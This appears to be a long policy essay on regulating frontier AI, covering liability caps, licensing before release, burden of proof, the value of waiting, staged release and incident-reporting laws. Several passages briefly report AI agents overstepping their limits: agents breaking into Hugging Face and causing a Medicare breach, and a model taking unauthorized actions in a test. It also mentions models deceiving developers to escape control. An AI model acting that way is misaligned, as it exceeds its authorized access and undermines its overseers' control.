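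Early American nuclear operators could not buy insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability and required them to insure up to the limit, leaving the public to bear any larger loss. A 1975 amendment also required operators to insure one another. If the losses from an accident exceed the operator's own insurance, every operator in the country has to contribute to a second layer of cover. The law also directs claims to the operator, so insurers don't have to cover several companies for the same accident.

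Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested that the act might be a good model for AI. Weil replied that it makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes, because it relieves companies of the largest losses. He thinks safety rules can make up for this at nuclear plants but not in frontier AI, where he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of catastrophe.

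The effect of a liability cap depends on how rich the developer is. Suppose a legislature capped liability in the safeguard example at $5bn and made every developer insure up to that amount, at premiums that reflected its precautions. The insurance would lead the developer worth $1bn to install the safeguard if it knew the probability was 3%. But the cap would lead a developer worth $100bn to skip the test, which it would have run under unlimited liability.

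A legislature could require the insurance without the cap, as Weil proposes. The policy's maximum payout already protects the insurer, and the developer would remain liable for the rest. Trout replies that a cap would lower premiums, and that a high cap might do little to reduce care because developers would probably not take much more care beyond a certain level of liability. In the safeguard example, that is true of a $6bn cap, which preserves the incentive to test, but not of a $5bn cap. To choose between the two caps, legislators would need to know a lot about the harm and the cost of preventing it.

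Making developers insure one another has a similar drawback. If five developers shared a $10bn loss equally, the one that caused it would pay $2bn, so a rich developer would have less reason to test than if it paid alone. In theory the other four would watch it more closely. But Trout notes that nuclear operators formed an effective body to police themselves only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, although they had been liable for one another's accidents since 1975. He thinks paying premiums in advance made the difference.

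Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium based on their risk of causing catastrophes too large for any private insurer to cover. This premium would work much like the tax on AI risk that Weil considers too difficult to calculate. Trout mentions prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, as a possible way to price the risk, but accepts that they need considerable work before a government could rely on them.

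## Licensing before release

Under licensing, a developer may not release its model until an official approves it, no matter how much the developer offers to pay. The official may know no more about the hazard than the developer does. If the developer were instead charged a premium for the risk of catastrophe, it could release the model as soon as it had paid.

A second hypothetical case shows the stakes of the official's decision. Releasing a model is worth $2bn to society, but the model has a 25% chance of doing $6bn of harm. A delay for testing would reduce the value of a release to $1.8bn. After release, nobody can recall the model or undo any harm.

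| Decision | Expected value to society |
|---|---|
| Release now | $0.5bn |
| Never release | nothing |
| Wait for tests that reveal the truth, and release only a harmless model | $1.35bn |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | $0.3bn |

Releasing the model now brings in $2bn but carries a 25% chance of a $6bn loss, so the expected gain is $0.5bn. With conclusive tests, there is a 75% chance of finding the model harmless and gaining $1.8bn. Otherwise the official refuses the license and nobody gains or loses anything, so the expected gain with testing is $1.35bn.

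### From training to release

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing process for frontier AI modeled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. A developer that planned to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would first have to apply for permission. The developer would describe the model, forecast how the model's abilities would grow during training, and let the regulator verify its safety and security measures.

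During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The experiments would take place after training. If the model met every requirement, the developer would receive a document stating how it could release the model and which precautions had to continue afterward.

Starting licensing early matters because some harm happens before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on an unreleased research model, so a license that covered only public release would not have applied to them. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned use inside a company among the main problems of enforcement. Requiring a license to train might not have prevented the break-in either, because OpenAI was running the kind of test that a licensing authority might demand. The authority would have had to inspect the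 test environment as well as the model.

A regulator can require only the tests that somebody has thought of. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat after its laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe.

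That disaster is an unusually good argument for licensing, because the first laboratory to test the liquid for toxicity found the poison. The necessary knowledge already existed, and the law only had to make companies use it. Many hazards of frontier models have no comparable test. *Certified Safe* accepts that regulators would struggle to write a complete list of requirements and to find a reliable experiment for each. It recommends urgent work on both, so that a licensing system could work later.

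### Who has to prove what

Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2011), in *Incentives to innovate and social harm*, distinguish two kinds of licensing. Under lenient authorization, an agency approves a product unless it finds evidence of harm, while under strict authorization it approves only if it finds evidence that the product is beneficial. This difference in the burden of proof affects the decision only when the evidence is inconclusive.

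The 2025 trial of novices in a biology laboratory could not establish whether language models had lowered the novices' success rate or more than doubled it. Given this result, a lenient agency would approve the models for lack of proof that they helped, while a strict agency that required proof that they did not double the success rate would refuse them.

Let β be the probability that a product is harmful and p the probability that the agency obtains conclusive evidence. A lenient agency approves a harmful product with probability β(1 − p), and a strict one refuses a beneficial product with probability (1 − β)(1 − p). If the tests in the release example are conclusive half the time, the lenient agency has a 12.5% chance of approving a harmful product, and the strict agency has a 37.5% chance of refusing a beneficial one.

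A wrong approval loses $4.2bn (the $6bn of harm less the $1.8bn that the release is worth), while a wrong refusal loses $1.8bn. The expected cost is $525m for wrong approvals and $675m for wrong refusals, so lenient authorization is slightly better. Strict authorization becomes better once the probability of harm passes 30%, or 15% if the possible harm were $12bn.

Better tests would make mistakes rarer but would not change these thresholds. An official who cannot tell a 25% risk from a 35% risk therefore cannot tell which rule is right. A legislature that assigns the burden of proof in effect makes that judgment for every model at once.

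Some tests always produce a result, but the result is sometimes wrong. The agency then has to choose a pass mark, and a mark that blocks more harmful models will usually block more harmless ones too. The table compares two hypothetical marks.

| | Easier mark | More demanding mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless models approved | 95% | 80% |
| Harmful models approved | 20% | 2% |
| Expected value if the harm is $6bn | $1.07bn | $1.06bn |
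| Expected value if the harm is $12bn | $0.77bn | $1.03bn |

The choice of mark hardly matters at $6bn, but the demanding mark is clearly better at $12bn. The easier mark is also much less safe than it looks if a developer can repeat the test in private and submit only a pass. A harmful model with a 20% chance of passing each attempt has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five, if the attempts are independent. The agency therefore needs to agree on the experiments in advance and see every result, as the process in *Certified Safe* would allow.

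The agency can also require different amounts of evidence for different products. According to Immordino and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration divides medical devices into three classes by risk. The least risky typically need no approval before sale. Makers of devices in the middle class usually have to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already approved, and makers of the riskiest usually have to submit clinical trials.

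METR's judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art resembles a finding of substantial equivalence. Such a finding takes little work, but it is reassuring only if people understand the earlier model. A series of small changes could also produce a model very different from the last one that anyone tested thoroughly.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a wilderness when people might later learn how much it was worth undeveloped. Development is permanent, but preserved land can still be developed later. A decision-maker who expects to learn more should therefore be more willing to preserve the land than one who ignores the possibility of learning more.

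The extra value of preservation is called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if there is uncertainty and an opportunity to learn.

In the release example, an official who ignored the possibility of learning would value release now at $0.5bn and release later at $0.3bn, and so would approve the model at once. Conclusive tests raise the value of waiting to $1.35bn. This $1.05bn increase is the quasi-option value, and it is more than five times the cost of the delay. This argument for precaution does not assume risk aversion, because it uses only average results.

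Licensing requires tests that work. If the tests have a probability r of revealing the truth, and the official approves the model when they reveal nothing, waiting is worth $0.3bn + $1.05bn × r. This exceeds the $0.5bn from releasing now only if r is above about 19%. A pause without an informative test costs $0.2bn and achieves nothing. For a hazard that nobody has imagined, r may be close to zero, and some hazards may become visible only when people use the model.

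The OECD also points out that a policy can cause irreversible losses. If a model would have helped doctors find a treatment, patients who die while its release is delayed cannot benefit later. With conclusive tests, waiting remains the better choice until the delay costs about $1.33bn, or about $0.67bn if the tests work only half the time. Irreversible harm therefore favors delay only when the permanent loss from releasing too early is larger than the permanent loss from waiting.

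Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible release, because nobody can retrieve the copies. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers has options short of full release, since it can release the model to some users first or withdraw it later. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value have to be modified when a decision-maker can develop part of a piece of land.

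*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applied similar reasoning to a good whose use may cause future damage, while scientists gradually learn how severe the damage is likely to be. The paper gave an economic interpretation to the precautionary principle, which appears in international treaties and some national laws. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich describe a version in which the prospect of scientific progress should not justify delaying preventive measures. They identify three effects that may support the principle: irreversibility, a precautionary effect and people's dislike of ambiguity.

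### Planning for the worst case

The value of waiting depends on the 25% figure, which may have no good basis. Maximin, a form of the worst-case rule in the safeguard example, does not use that figure. It chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Releasing the model now could lose $4bn, while refusing it forever loses nothing, so maximin forbids an immediate release.

The rule is most attractive when the possible harm is catastrophic, nobody can justify an estimate of its probability, and the benefits of going ahead are modest. An official in that position does not have to choose between experts who put the risk at 5% and experts who put it at 50%.

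But maximin gives the same answer however unlikely the harm is. If the chance of harm were 0.1%, an immediate release would be worth $1.994bn on average, but the rule would still forbid it. An official who has reason to believe that a risk is tiny is not completely ignorant, and should take that into account.

Maximin also depends on which outcomes people list. Suppose the model could stop an epidemic that would otherwise cost $10bn. Refusing to release the model would then have the worse worst case, so maximin would require its release. Both supporters and opponents of a model could use maximin to support their side by describing a bad enough disaster. Gollier and Treich warn that people can misuse the precautionary principle in a related way, for demagogy or to protect an industry from competition, when the scientific evidence is incomplete.

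Maximin also ranks a permanent ban and waiting for conclusive tests equally, even though waiting is worth $1.35bn on average and the ban is worth nothing. This is because neither can end worse than zero.

The release example does not need such an extreme rule. With conclusive tests, waiting is better than releasing now at any probability of harm above about 4.8%, and better than a ban at any probability below 100%. Experts with very different estimates of that probability could therefore agree to wait. Waiting is also the minimax-regret choice, because it can fall at most $0.2bn short of the best option, compared with $4bn for an immediate release and $2bn for a ban. These calculations depend on the tests being conclusive. If the tests are uninformative, an official who rejects both probabilities and worst-case reasoning has no obvious way to decide.

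### Approval compared with penalties

A government could instead let developers release their models, then fine them if the models prove harmful. Immordino and colleagues compare this approach with both kinds of authorization and with no intervention. Unlike most studies of accidents, theirs includes the possibility that a firm will do less research if it expects the government to restrict what it discovers.

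In this analysis, a firm pays for research that may produce a new technology. If the research succeeds, the firm can choose among uses ranging from mild to intensive. More intensive uses earn more profit but do more damage if the technology is harmful. The agency has the same probability, p, of finding conclusive evidence whether it investigates before or after the firm acts.

If there is no limit on fines, approval is never the best policy. When harm is unlikely, the government should not intervene, because the research is worth encouraging. When harm is more likely, it should use fines, which it can adjust to discourage the most damaging uses while allowing less damaging ones. Approval is a yes-or-no decision, so it cannot be adjusted in this way.

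The result changes if a fine cannot exceed the firm's profit. Suppose a developer would earn $1bn by releasing a model it knew to be harmful, and the agency could prove the harm half the time. A $2bn fine would remove the expected profit, but a fine capped at $1bn would leave the developer with an expected $500m. Immordino and colleagues find that as harm becomes more likely, the best policy changes from no intervention to fines, and then to strict authorization. Lenient authorization does as well as fines over part of the range where fines are the best policy.

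When the possible loss is large compared with the possible gain, the only remaining options are lenient authorization when harm is less likely and strict authorization when it is more likely. The release example meets this condition because an immediate release gains $2bn if the model is harmless and loses $4bn if it is harmful. The condition also holds whenever society is averse to risk.

Two extensions are relevant to frontier AI. If firms are racing to develop a technology, the government can regulate more strictly, because it has less reason to worry that they will do too little research. If courts often fail to recognize harm, fines deter less, so requiring approval before release is the better policy in more cases.

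Evidence from medicine suggests that requiring approval discourages research. Congress tightened the American rules for approving drugs in 1962. Between 1960–61 and 1967–70, the number of new drugs introduced in the United States per dollar of research fell about sixfold. It also fell about threefold in Britain, so the American rules cannot explain all of the decline. Immordino and colleagues cite a comparison of the two countries, which concluded that tighter regulation had contributed to the American decline.

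The analysis assumes that a firm whose research succeeds also learns whether its technology is harmful, and so knows when it risks a fine. This limits how well the analysis applies when nobody knows the hazards. A developer that does not know whether its model is harmful can respond only to the expected fine. With a $1bn profit, a 25% chance of harm and a fine capped at $1bn, it would expect to pay at most $250m and would release the model. Fines would then deter developers even less than the analysis suggests.

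Evidence is probably easier to find after release than before, because investigators can learn a great deal from an accident. This makes it easier to prove harm and impose a fine. But if the harm is irreversible, the better evidence arrives too late to prevent it.

### Whether approval makes developers investigate

Efficient fines and bans can remove a firm's reason to investigate, but Figueroa and colleagues also show when the power to ban a product without proof of harm can restore that reason.

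In Figueroa and colleagues' analysis, the regulator cares about the public and ignores the firm's profits. Suppose the developer and the public each receive half of the $2bn in the release example. The regulator compares the public's $1bn with $1.5bn of expected harm and wants to ban the model. But with the developer's profits included, the untested model does more good than harm on average, so Figueroa and colleagues would forbid the regulator to ban it without proof.

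The developer then has no reason to run even a free test. It earns $1bn by releasing the model untested. If it waits for conclusive tests, it has a 75% chance of earning $900m (half of $1.8bn), or $675m on average. If the regulator may ban any untested model, an untested release earns nothing, and the developer would pay up to $675m for the tests.

The same power can lead to too much testing. A developer that kept the whole benefit of the release would pay up to $1.35bn for tests that are worth only $0.85bn to society. Figueroa and colleagues likewise find that a firm investigates too much when it can earn nothing without proof, which they compare to an approval system.

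The power to ban a product has to come with limits on fines and on the regulator's own investigations, because otherwise the firm may leave the investigating to the regulator. Even with these limits, the power is effective only if the expected harm exceeds the public's share of the benefit. When the expected harm is smaller, a regulator that cares about the public will allow the product anyway, and no combination of fines, bans and investigations will make the firm look for evidence.

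Getting a firm to investigate more may not be worth distorting the regulator's decisions. In one set of numerical examples, a product is worth 2 in total, of which the public receives 1. When the expected harm is 1.49, the firm would ideally devote 40% of its resources to studying harm, but under the best available policy it devotes none. When the expected harm is 1.65, the best policy allows bans without proof, and the firm devotes 38%, against an ideal of 43%. A difference of about 10% in expected harm therefore reverses the best policy, and estimates of the harm from frontier models are nowhere near that precise.

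Figueroa and colleagues criticize systems that put the whole burden of proof on the firm. They would let a product enter the market and have the regulator investigate it there, because the regulator can sometimes learn about the harm more cheaply than the firm can. In their model, however, the regulator can act only after the product enters the market, and they assume for simplicity that the product does no harm during the investigation.

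This assumption leaves out the main danger that licensing is meant to prevent. Hugging Face would have gained little from an investigation of OpenAI's agents that began after the break-in. A licensing authority can also run its own tests before release, much as the UK AI Security Institute tests models, so the developer does not have to do all the investigation.

Another simplification is that whatever the firm finds becomes public. Figueroa and colleagues expect regulators to become more cautious if firms can hide their findings, and this caution could make firms investigate either more or less. Because developers have reasons to avoid creating damaging records, an authority would need the power to inspect failed tests as well as successful ones.

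### The dispute over licensing frontier AI

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, Kovač (2021) argues that AI may develop in ways its designers did not intend and cause more harm than the responsible companies can pay for. Liability might then neither deter the harm nor compensate the victims. Kovač concludes that the debate over controlling such hazards comes down to how to design efficient safety regulation that applies before harm occurs.

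Developers' inability to pay for the harm their models cause is a strong reason to act before release. The argument for licensing is weaker when it relies on hazards nobody has thought of, because a licensing authority can't test for them either. An official can refuse a model without naming a hazard, but then has no basis for refusing one model and approving another. Licensing may still help indirectly if broad testing or longer observation leads someone to notice an unexpected hazard.

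*Certified Safe* gives more practical reasons why licensing might suit frontier AI. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so an agency would have few applications to review. Developers also build these models in broadly similar stages, at which an agency could inspect them. The paper lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the public supporters of approval regulation.

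Established companies may support a policy even if it would not make AI safer, because a demanding licensing process could protect them from new competitors. This is the kind of misuse that Gollier and Treich have in mind. A threshold based on computing power would exempt smaller developers, but *Certified Safe* warns that it may also cover safe models.

Companies may also gain influence over the agency. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a central agency may be easier to capture than many courts in different states. *Corruption and the regulation of innovation* finds that the effect of outright corruption depends on the burden of proof: it makes lenient authorization worse for society, but can benefit society under strict authorization by reducing excessive investment. This result concerns investment incentives in a simplified setting, and gives little reason to tolerate bribery in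 an agency meant to prevent catastrophes.

Weil's objection that regulators must judge a danger earlier than a jury, and with less information, also applies to licensing, as the release example shows. An official choosing between lenient and strict authorization must decide whether the chance of harm is above or below 30% before the model is released.

But the developer has to decide about the release as early as the official does. Under liability, fear of what a jury will later find can be enough to make the developer wait for tests without an official telling it to. A strictly liable developer that received half the benefit and expected to pay for all the harm would lose an average of $0.5bn by releasing the model untested, and gain $675m by waiting for conclusive tests.

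If the developer could pay at most $1bn, it would expect to gain $750m from an untested release and would go ahead. An official who knew no more than the developer, and far less than a later jury, could still improve the result by requiring the tests. Weil's objection to licensing is therefore strongest when developers can pay for the harm and weakest when a catastrophe would bankrupt them.

Weil himself sees a possible need for direct regulation of published weights because of their effect on competitors, a concern that has little to do with solvency. If competitors learn from a model that one company publishes, a rival may feel pressure to rush out something dangerous. No court would make the first company pay for the resulting harm, because the connection is too remote. A licensing authority could consider that effect before the weights became public, although the effect would be very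 hard to predict.

An official may also license a model that turns out to be dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. A legislature could decide that approval protects a developer from lawsuits, but they advise caution. The case for caution is stronger when nobody knows the hazards, because approval after inconclusive tests is weak evidence that a model is safe. A developer that remains liable also has a reason to keep looking for hazards after it is licensed.

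By 2025, some federal politicians in the United States were supporting a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. That June, Weil criticized such proposals because he thought they could leave a regulatory vacuum. Depending on its wording, a moratorium could also have prevented a state from creating its own licensing agency.

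## Rules that change as evidence arrives

Under adaptive regulation, an official who cannot tell whether a model is dangerous can let the developer release it to a few users instead of banning it or allowing a full release. The official can then watch what happens and widen the release or end it. A limited release can produce evidence that no laboratory test would. But it exposes some people to the hazard, and it works only if somebody notices the warning signs and has the power to act on them.

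### From limited release to expansion or withdrawal

The cycle starts with a limited release, perhaps to a few thousand customers or without some of the model's tools. The developer monitors the model and reports incidents to an agency. The agency compares the reports with a trigger, a rule set in advance for how much evidence will stop the release and how much will allow it to expand. If the model passes, the developer expands the release and the cycle repeats with more users.

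In the release example, the model is worth $2bn to society but has a 25% chance of doing $6bn of harm. After a small trial, expansion is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below about 30%. If the trial produces an incident that is three times as likely with a harmful model as with a harmless one, the chance of harm rises to 50% and the agency should stop the release. An incident that is only 1.2 times as likely raises the chance to about 29%, so expansion can go ahead.

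Setting the trigger beforehand limits the discretion of people who want a project to continue. Despite security alerts, OpenAI itself decided to continue a cyber evaluation in June 2026 and to restart its evaluations in July. A rule requiring outside review after any such alert would have given those decisions to somebody else.

### A trial on 5% of users

Suppose the developer in the release example first offers the model to 5% of its users, and the trial reveals whether the model is harmful. If it is harmless, the developer expands the release, and the delay reduces the total benefit to $1.8bn. If it is harmful, the developer withdraws it after society has received 5% of the benefit, or $100m. The result then depends on how much harm the trial did.

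| | Chance | Harm shrinks with exposure | Trial can cause the full harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless model, then expansion | 75% | gain of $1.8bn | gain of $1.8bn |
| Harmful model, then withdrawal | 25% | loss of $0.2bn | loss of $5.9bn |
| Average | | gain of $1.3bn | loss of $0.125bn |

If exposing fewer users reduces the harm, the trial is worth far more than releasing the model to everyone at once ($0.5bn) and almost as much as waiting for conclusive laboratory tests ($1.35bn). Bad medical advice is a harm of this kind, because a twentieth of the users will receive roughly a twentieth of the advice.

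If a single user could do the full $6bn of damage, for example by making a virus, the trial is worse than an immediate release because it delays the benefits without reducing the harm. Even if nobody knows which kind of harm to expect, the trial is better than an immediate release as long as the chance that the trial could cause the full harm is below about 56%.

These figures assume that the trial always detects a harmful model. If it does so only some of the time, but limiting exposure still reduces harm, the trial is worth $0.3bn plus $1bn times the probability of detection. It beats an immediate release only if that probability exceeds 20%. A laboratory test with the same probability of detection is worth slightly more, so a trial is the better choice mainly when real use is more informative than laboratory testing.

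Small trials can easily miss rare warning signs. Suppose a harmful model would cause an average of 40 minor incidents if everyone used it during the trial period. A trial with 5% of users would have an 86% chance of revealing at least one. If the average were only four, that chance would fall to 18%, and the trial would no longer be worthwhile. Expanding it to 20% of users would raise the chance to 55% and the value of the trial from about $0.48bn to $0.77bn, but would also expose four times as many people to the model.

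### Whether people can learn without using the technology

Two economic studies of AI adoption disagree about gradual release, mainly because they make different assumptions about where evidence comes from.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. Everyone becomes more optimistic about the technology as time passes without a disaster, whether or not anybody is using it. The best policy is therefore to adopt it first in the sectors where the possible damage is smallest and to add others as confidence grows.

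In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen, and if it does, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology could not then abandon it, and the damage would be one to five times what each sector produces. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. Twenty years without a disaster would reduce the estimated chance of one only from 20% to about 8%.

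In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption should take almost 60 years if the new technology improves by 3.8% a year. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster, for two reasons. They assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster progress makes being unable to abandon it more harmful. Faster progress also makes future benefits so large that a short delay matters relatively little. In sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the value of what the new technology produces, adoption should instead be faster when the technology improves faster.

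Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, and may start in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax at the same rate in every sector slows adoption but cannot change which sectors adopt first. A regulator can change that by allowing the technology in the less dangerous sectors first and barring it from the rest until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no joint trials by firms and officials. The regulator needs some idea of which uses are most dangerous, so this approach offers little protection against a hazard nobody has imagined.

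*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption, so that people discover harm only by using AI. More use makes discovery more likely, and delay produces no evidence. When adoption is reversible, society can use AI widely in the first of the model's two periods and abandon it in the second if it proves harmful.

Suppose the harm would be three times the benefit, as in the release example, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without any prospect of learning, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below a third. If use reveals whether AI is harmful and adoption is reversible, the limit rises to about 49%, because the information is worth some early losses.

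If adoption is irreversible, some caution is warranted again. With a 25% chance of harm, the best level of use in the first period is about 78% of the maximum. With a 35% chance, it is about 46%, even though without learning, AI would do more harm than good on average. Partial adoption is still worthwhile because it provides information while leaving room to hold back.

The right assumption depends on the hazard. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and worker replacement as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Laboratory tests are more informative about dangerous abilities that someone can name. The UK AI Security Institute saw Claude Mythos 5 take unauthorized actions in a test, whereas the Medicare breach came from an agent doing ordinary research inside OpenAI.

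Both studies assume that damage grows in proportion to use, so neither fits a catastrophe that one user or one agent could cause. Gans says he is mainly concerned with familiar harms, such as automation and threats to cybersecurity, and that much of the worry about catastrophe concerns more general forms of AI. In an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. That advice suits a 5% trial only if harm shrinks with exposure.

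### Testing before release and learning after it

A regulator that can use both laboratory tests and real-world evidence has to decide how much of each to require. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) studies this choice for a product that is either good or bad for society. Before release, a firm pays to test the product, and everyone sees the results. After release, use of the product keeps producing evidence. Nobody pays for this evidence directly, but a bad product does harm while the evidence accumulates.

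The ideal policy has three cutoffs for the estimated probability that the product is good. The firm should release the product when the probability reaches the highest cutoff, withdraw it from sale if the probability later falls to the middle one, and stop pre-release testing if the probability falls to the lowest. It can make sense to keep testing a product that would be too risky to leave on sale, because in this model a test costs money but hurts nobody.

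An unregulated firm would ignore all three cutoffs. It earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one, so it releases the product untested and never withdraws it. Henry and colleagues compare three ways to correct this: liability, orders to withdraw products, and authorization, under which a regulator controls both release and withdrawal.

Strict liability for the full harm works perfectly if the firm also collects the full benefit, but less well if much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose the developer in the release example receives half of the $2bn benefit and owes the full $6bn if the model is harmful. It will release the model without testing only if the chance of harm is below a sixth, although society would gain at any chance below a third. For the same reason, it would withdraw the model too readily after release.

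Cutting damages to $3bn would correct that decision, because the developer would then face half of society's gains and half of its losses. But the developer would still pay the whole cost of testing. Conclusive tests are worth $850m to society but only $425m to the developer, so it would refuse to pay $600m for them. Henry and colleagues find that no level of liability solves both problems when benefits spill over to others. Even at the best level, the firm gives up on testing too soon and releases too early.

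A withdrawal order takes the product off sale but lets the firm keep its earlier profits. Success is therefore worth more to the firm than under liability that leads to withdrawal on the same evidence, so the firm is more willing to test. It will always do at least some testing, since a product that only just meets the standard would have to leave the market at once. It may release earlier or later than under liability, because higher profits make it impatient but entering with stronger evidence postpones a possible withdrawal.

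Authorization controls release and withdrawal directly, but the firm still decides when to abandon testing. If the firm collects nearly all the benefit from the product, it tests too much. It keeps paying for tests on an unpromising product in the hope of a lucky run of results, because it would profit from approval even if the product were bad. The firm gives up too soon if most of the benefit goes to others.

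The best combination therefore depends on how much of the benefit goes to others. When that share is small, the regulator should set the ideal standards for release and withdrawal and use liability to discourage excessive testing. When it is large, firms should face no liability, because liability would only make them abandon useful research sooner. The regulator should also accept slightly weaker evidence than the ideal to approve a product or leave it on sale. A small relaxation of an ideal standard does society very little harm but gives the firm a noticeably better chance of recovering its research costs.

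This is what Henry and colleagues mean by lenient authorization. It doesn't mean an agency should approve every product it cannot prove harmful. Leniency is also only a substitute for subsidies. If the government could easily subsidize tests, it could keep the ideal standards and still get enough research.

Henry and colleagues connect their result to preemption, the legal doctrine that official approval protects a firm from later lawsuits. American law is inconsistent on this. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval protected a medical device maker, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) it allowed a lawsuit over an approved drug. Aircraft regulation relies more on liability. The Boeing 737 MAX received its certificate 394 days after its first flight, and one aircraft manufacturer approved about 90% of its own design decisions.

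Frontier models may well produce large benefits that their developers don't collect, as Ramakrishnan argues. On this analysis, such benefits support lenient authorization without liability. But the analysis assumes that once a product is in use, evidence will emerge without anyone searching for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both had evidence of break-ins in their records and did not find it until they searched. If developers search because they face liability, removing it also reduces what a regulator can learn after release.

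The result also depends on harm building up over time, so that withdrawal can prevent most of it. Henry and colleagues note that if the harm comes all at once, liability no longer leads the firm to withdraw the product afterward, because the damage is done. A withdrawal order also comes too late if the first bad event is the catastrophe. Prevention then depends mostly on testing before release, which is a reason not to accept weaker evidence for approval.

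*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) considers two competing paths of research and finds that measures applied after harm occurs, particularly liability, outperform restrictions imposed beforehand in many scenarios. It also calls for regulation that responds to new information.

### When to promise not to reopen a decision

A regulator that can change its mind may discourage companies from acting at all. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) study an activity whose effects become known only after it starts, when stopping it is costly. Their main example is a merger, but they also discuss drugs, genetically modified organisms and oil drilling.

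Suppose a model would earn its developer $100m a year for five years. There is a 75% chance that it is safe and worth $400m a year to society, including the developer's profit. Otherwise it costs society $600m a year. The first year reveals which is true, and withdrawing the model then would cost the developer $1.8bn in refunds and broken contracts.

A regulator free to reopen the case would withdraw an unsafe model, because this would prevent $2.4bn of further losses. The developer foresees this and expects to lose $50m by releasing the model, so it never does. If the regulator promises not to reopen the case, the developer releases the model and society gains an expected $750m, even though an unsafe model would stay in use for five years.

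Compensation would be better still. If the regulator promised to pay the developer $200m if it withdrew the model, the developer would break even on average. Society would gain an expected $900m, because the regulator could still withdraw an unsafe model. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest a softer standard for withdrawal where compensation is impossible, but they recognize that outsiders would find it hard to check whether a regulator was following it.

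A promise not to reopen a decision makes sense only if the activity is beneficial on average even when nobody can stop it. In this example, that condition fails if an unsafe model costs society more than $1.2bn a year. Officials who cannot put an upper bound on the possible harm from a frontier model cannot show that the condition holds, so they have little basis for making the promise.

Being able to reverse a decision can also justify allowing a risky activity. If the unsafe model cost $1.6bn a year, a permanent release would lose money on average. Releasing the model and reviewing it after one year would still be worthwhile if withdrawing it cost less than $4.4bn and the developer was willing to go ahead. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that the case for allowing an activity and reviewing it later is stronger when its effects are more uncertain and last longer.

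The threat of review may also improve a company's behavior while officials are watching, since the company wants to keep its approval. But the threat also gives the company a reason to make the approval harder to reverse. Ottaviani and Wickelgren mention Facebook's integration of its platform with WhatsApp, which would make it harder to separate the two companies. An AI developer could similarly encourage hospitals or banks to depend on a model before the evidence arrived.

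### What the reporting and audit laws reveal

Adaptive rules need a supply of evidence, and several governments now require developers to provide some. These requirements differ in what developers must disclose and in how the recipient can act on it.

| Rule | What it reveals | Who learns it | Who can act, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general can seek fines for breaking the law |
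| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours of the developer's determining that one has occurred | The state | The state can seek fines for breaking the law |
| The EU's AI Act | Serious incidents, plus documents and access to models on request | The European Commission | The Commission can require changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries are valuable because the agents behind the 2026 break-ins were working inside companies rather than for the public.

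The law defines critical incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, unless an evaluation was designed to bring out that behavior. An agent's break-in to a company's servers might therefore not count if nobody was injured, even though a regulator most needs to hear about near misses like this.

Neither state's deadline would have helped during the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach, because both depend on what the developer has found. A 15-day deadline could have shortened the month that followed, if the incident qualified. But a deadline that starts on discovery may give developers another reason not to look for incidents. Requiring them to review test records regularly would remove much of that incentive.

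The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's shorter reporting deadline gives officials earlier warning, though early reports will often be incomplete. Neither state's reporting rule is a licensing system, so an official who receives an alarming report may have to find authority in another law or persuade the developer to stop.

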